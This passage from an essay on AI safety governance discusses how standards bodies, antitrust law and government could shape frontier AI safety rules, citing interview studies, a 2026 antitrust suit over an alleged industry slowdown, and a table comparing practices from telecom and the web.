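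The people at risk have much less influence. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while campaigners struggle to find five hours. Another thought it takes more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

The companies that know most about frontier models have often stayed away from standards work. Cihon found leading AI laboratories "conspicuously absent" from it in 2019, and Roberts and Ziosi later heard much the same about OpenAI. Interviewees thought such companies had little reason to learn the procedures, because their models work without international standards. The body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning would bring in their knowledge of frontier models, but it would also put the three companies in charge.

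Even developers that take part may not want to share what they know. A phone maker has to agree with its rivals on the signals that phones exchange, but an AI developer can keep its training methods and failed safeguards secret. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only models that were already public (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). An analysis in Lawfare, cited by the International Center for Law & Economics, suggested that antitrust concerns might hold back joint work on unreleased models.

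### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead applies this to four ways in which developers might pause work on dangerous models, taken from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

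- A developer decides on its own to pause. This carries little risk, because there is no agreement.
- Developers sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails a test. A court could well treat this as an illegal limit on output.
- Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor finds a danger in anyone's model. This is still risky, although independent and objective tests would help the developers' case.
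- The law requires developers to pause. Obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

Felstead also notes that US law applies the rule of reason to the work of standards development organisations. An industry body would therefore probably face less legal risk writing tests and reporting forms than telling all its members to stop releasing models. In a system with regular updates and emergency rules, the industry could write much of the regular material, but any order to stop releases would be safer coming from a government.

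AI companies that cooperate can quickly face antitrust claims. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow progress, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide, but no court had approved this by 3 October (Levine, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, 2026).

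The suit is weak evidence about the legal risk of writing standards because it concerns an alleged agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But anyone planning an AI standards body now has to consider that paying customers might sue.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies need not wait for one. Senators had already tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration was hostile. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual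 Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). According to a Law360 headline, the administration saw the request as an attempt by the companies to protect themselves from competition (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether AI companies needed special protection to coordinate on safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. Several suggested that the Justice Department could review a particular plan and tell the companies whether it would object. One thought a standards organisation might deal with safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that keep out competitors.

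The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel itself, so the answers show a range of expert opinion but not how antitrust lawyers as a whole would split. But Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

Companies still lack up-to-date guidance on how far competitors may cooperate. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on the subject in the last weeks of the previous administration without replacing them, as CEI, a free-market research group, complained. The guidelines dated from 2000, and the two agencies were working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

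### Leaving the newest problems to faster bodies

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about how well formal standards bodies such as ISO can handle advanced AI. The experts included people who write standards, people who work for competing organisations, and people in government and business who use the standards. Roberts and Ziosi wanted this mix partly because committee members have an interest in their own institutions. One interviewee said that ISO is a hammer and that some standards-makers see every problem as a nail.

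The study centred on fairness in language models. Many existing fairness standards suit programs that sort people into groups, such as those that decide which applicants get an interview. A language model writes text for thousands of purposes, so a fair result is harder to define, and experts have less settled knowledge to agree on. Including more people made committees slower still, because newcomers sometimes reopened questions that the others had almost resolved.

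Roberts and Ziosi considered replacing ISO with newer bodies, as happened with internet protocols. They decided against it because companies have less reason to cooperate on standards that address harms to others than on those protocols, and because governments already rely on the older bodies. They also rejected wider use of ISO's fast procedures because these would weaken consensus within ISO and still be too slow.

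The proposed solution is to divide the work. Formal bodies should handle "trailing-edge" matters that people already understand fairly well, such as how a company should manage risk. Faster partners, such as government AI institutes and industry groups, should write the "leading-edge" technical details, such as how to test the newest models. MLCommons, which maintains the AILuminate test, already has a formal link to the ISO/IEC committee on AI, but links with the government institutes seem weak.

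Roberts and Ziosi caution that their case is not meant to represent every issue in AI. The findings on speed and weak incentives should also apply to catastrophic risks, because they have little to do with fairness. Disagreement about values may be a smaller problem there. One interviewee said that a standard based on a common American test for discrimination would be illegal in Britain. Most governments can agree that a chatbot should not help someone make a biological weapon, though they may still disagree about how much risk to accept.

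The proposed division of labour is harder to apply to catastrophic risks. Fairness problems show up in everyday use, and discrimination law offers some protection while a standard matures. For some catastrophic risks, a standard that waits until the problem is well understood could come after a disaster. The faster partners would therefore need a way to make their rules binding, which the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, does not have. But security is a further reason to give them the detailed tests, because an ISO/IEC committee with 45 participating countries is a poor place to discuss exactly which questions would help someone build a weapon.

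Mueller and Yoo are more optimistic about standards. They argue that standards, though imperfect, are better than legislation as it works in practice. They point out that EU lawmakers had to rework the draft AI Act after ChatGPT appeared. They also describe SB 1047, a California bill that relied on a threshold of 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and within months the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had reportedly matched advanced Western models with far less computing power.

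The disagreement is partly about definitions. Roberts and Ziosi use "standards" to mean the products of formal international bodies, while Mueller and Yoo also discuss the work of newer groups such as MLCommons. Standards are easier to call adaptable if that work counts. Mueller and Yoo also admit that standards bodies reproduce some of government's delays to keep their legitimacy, and that a standard written too early may give only an illusion of safety.

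Mueller and Yoo see competition between standards bodies as another advantage. Tim Berners-Lee and other early browser developers, for example, set up the W3C because they were frustrated with slow progress at the IETF. But companies have less reason to abandon a weak safety standard than a poor web standard, which causes problems for the companies that use it, because a weak safety standard may suit them. Mueller and Yoo reply that public anger, lawsuits and the threat of regulation would discourage companies from choosing the weakest rules. Those pressures are real, but the threat of regulation works only if companies believe it, and lawsuits mostly come after the damage.

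Their case is strongest for standards that a government is prepared to back. In a comment on the post by O'Keefe and colleagues, someone who appears to be Cihon points to another limit, which is that standards usually spread good practice from the leading companies to the rest and so have difficulty influencing the leaders. In frontier AI, those leaders are the companies that a safety standard most needs to affect.

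The table applies these differences to the main practices from telecom, the internet, Wi-Fi and web certificates.

| Practice | Does it transfer to AI safety? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staged freeze | With changes | A body can fix rules on logs, access and reporting in advance, but has to keep its list of dangerous capabilities open. |
| Draft trials | Yes | Testers can try a draft evaluation on current models while the old one still counts. |
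| Interim release | With changes | A partial safeguard can help before the full standard is ready, but it needs an expiry date and someone to enforce it. |
| Effective dates, models on developers' servers | Yes | The developer can change the safeguards or withdraw the model by the date. |
| Effective dates, published weights | No | New rules can't reach private copies, and a date announced in advance may encourage early release. |
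| Enforcement by a private gatekeeper | No, at present | No company controls access to AI as browser makers control access to the web, and no program can check whether a model is safe. |
| Enforcement by a government | With changes | It can cover internal use and order a pause without antitrust risk, but it needs expert testers and cooperation from other countries. |
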